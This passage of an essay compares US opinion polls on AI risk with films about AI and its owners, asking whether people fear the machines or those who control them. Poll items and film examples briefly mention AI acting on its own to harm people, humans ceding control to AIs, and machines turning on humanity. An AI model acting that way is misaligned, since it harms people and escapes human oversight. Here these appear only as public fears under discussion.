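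A CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026 produced a clearer ranking. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). However, respondents could have been thinking of a scammer with a chatbot as easily as someone like Nathan in *Ex Machina*.

A smaller study measured concern about scams and authoritarian control separately. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports how 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems in October 2025, after reading a short explanation of each. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and then authoritarian control, in which a regime or another powerful body uses AI to watch and suppress people. Job losses ranked fourth, concentration of power fifth and people gradually ceding control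 to AIs seventh.

The gap between fifth and seventh place is too small to mean much. But authoritarian control, an owner story in which the owner is a government, scored reliably higher than either. The participants were volunteers from an online recruitment service, so the ranking may not hold for the whole country.

Polls about the military also show worry about obedient machines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51 percent of Americans opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. YouGov (2026) found that more people supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. People may object to such uses because they distrust the generals, distrust the software, or think a human should make such decisions.

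Many people still fear AI itself, though the share found in polls depends on the question. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 percent of Americans said that AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That figure includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. The following month, only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports. Selected polls could therefore be used to argue either that people fear machines more than their owners or that they fear the owners more.

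The polls are therefore good evidence that the public fears the people who control AI, but very little evidence that it fears control by one person. Pollsters usually ask about companies. Napolitan News Service (2025), for instance, found that 59 percent of voters thought AI gave more power to the companies that create it than to the people who use it. Some of these voters may have been thinking of Musk or Altman, and others of a faceless firm like the one in *Alien*.

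### Which came first

Polls show that American voters' suspicion had moved from government to technology companies by June 2026, months before *Artificial* was first screened at a festival, so the film cannot have caused the change. None of these polls goes back as far as *Metropolis* or the film of *Colossus*, so they cannot show whether the fear came before those films.

Some commentators think films have shaped how the public sees AI. *AI's PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column from Blaze Media, argues that science fiction has "trained audiences" for decades to associate AI with dystopia. It cites an NBC News poll in which 46 percent of voters felt negative about AI and 26 percent positive, but the poll doesn't show what caused those feelings. The column's examples are *2001* and *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people, so they would not explain why anyone distrusts a chief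 executive. The column also blames AI's poor image on job losses, poor-quality AI content and alarming statements by people in the industry.

*Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina* both showed owners of powerful machines well before 2019, when most voters still considered big government the greater threat. That timing doesn't fit well with the idea that films taught the public to fear such owners. Films may have had a slow effect that became visible only when real companies began to behave like fictional ones, but this theory is hard to test because it allows for any delay.

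Other explanations for this distrust do not involve films. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that ordinary people do not trust companies, governments or the technology industry, and that the causes "go back decades". He has an interest in saying so, because his company was founded only in 2021. But Russell Brandom, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, also pointed to past experience, arguing that people distrust Zuckerberg's promises about AI because of what they have seen of social media. Common Dreams reports both views. When Navigator asked which industries had too much influence over American politics, more people picked oil and gas (40 percent) than technology and AI companies (34 percent), though distrust of oil and gas is not usually attributed to science fiction.

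Few people bring up science fiction themselves. When Fox News asked voters what they thought of AI, 1 percent gave an answer about science fiction fears. People can't always identify what has influenced them, as Vicsek and Pinter's interviews with students in Budapest showed. Recent films such as Guadagnino's about Altman fit the polls, but the simplest explanation is that screenwriters and poll respondents have been reacting to the same companies, rather than to each other.

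### Where stories and polls part

In both the films and the polls, a few people make the important decisions about AI and everybody else has little say. The spectators in "Answer" are in much the same position as the 78.4 percent in the Verasight poll.

The solutions people favour in surveys differ from those in films. In the Bryson Gillette survey, adults most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth. In films, such organisations rarely save anyone. Film characters also tend to destroy the machine or lock it away, but in the CBS News poll very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country needed it to compete, and many hoped it would lead to medical discoveries.

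But the July YouGov poll showed that many of the people who want an institution to restrain AI don't trust the institutions they have. A character like Ethan Hunt may appeal to viewers because he lets them imagine AI under control without having to trust Congress.

The largest difference is in what people worry about. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 percent on children's safety online and 58 percent on jobs. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports similar views among voters. The pattern is the same for technology in general. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 70 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on corporate power, 84 percent were concerned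 about misinformation and 83 percent about privacy, but only 41 percent were concerned about technology ending the human race.

Stories about one person's control of AI do include threats to privacy and jobs, but seldom as the main danger. In *Ex Machina* and *Spider-Man: Far From Home*, a powerful owner can spy on people, but the spying is a step toward something more dramatic. Unemployment matters more in *R.U.R.* and "With Folded Hands", where people have nothing left to do, but both stories soon move on to the end of humanity or of human freedom.

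Job losses and the loss of privacy don't suit a plot that depends on a single starting act. Thousands of employers decide separately whether to replace their staff, so a hero can't stop them all with one act, such as stealing a key. Privacy also tends to disappear gradually, often with the customer's consent.

A worry about jobs can also be a worry about control. A pollster writing for the Foundation for American Innovation describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI was shifting power from workers like them to companies and employers. A poll that lists "jobs" and "concentration of power" as separate items would count this worry under only one of them, or count it twice.

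Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose greatest concern about AI was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, though he did not mention who would own them. Then he brought up *The Terminator*, which he remembered as a film in which robots came back and killed everybody. "People relate to that," he said, and added that he could do nothing to control where AI was going.
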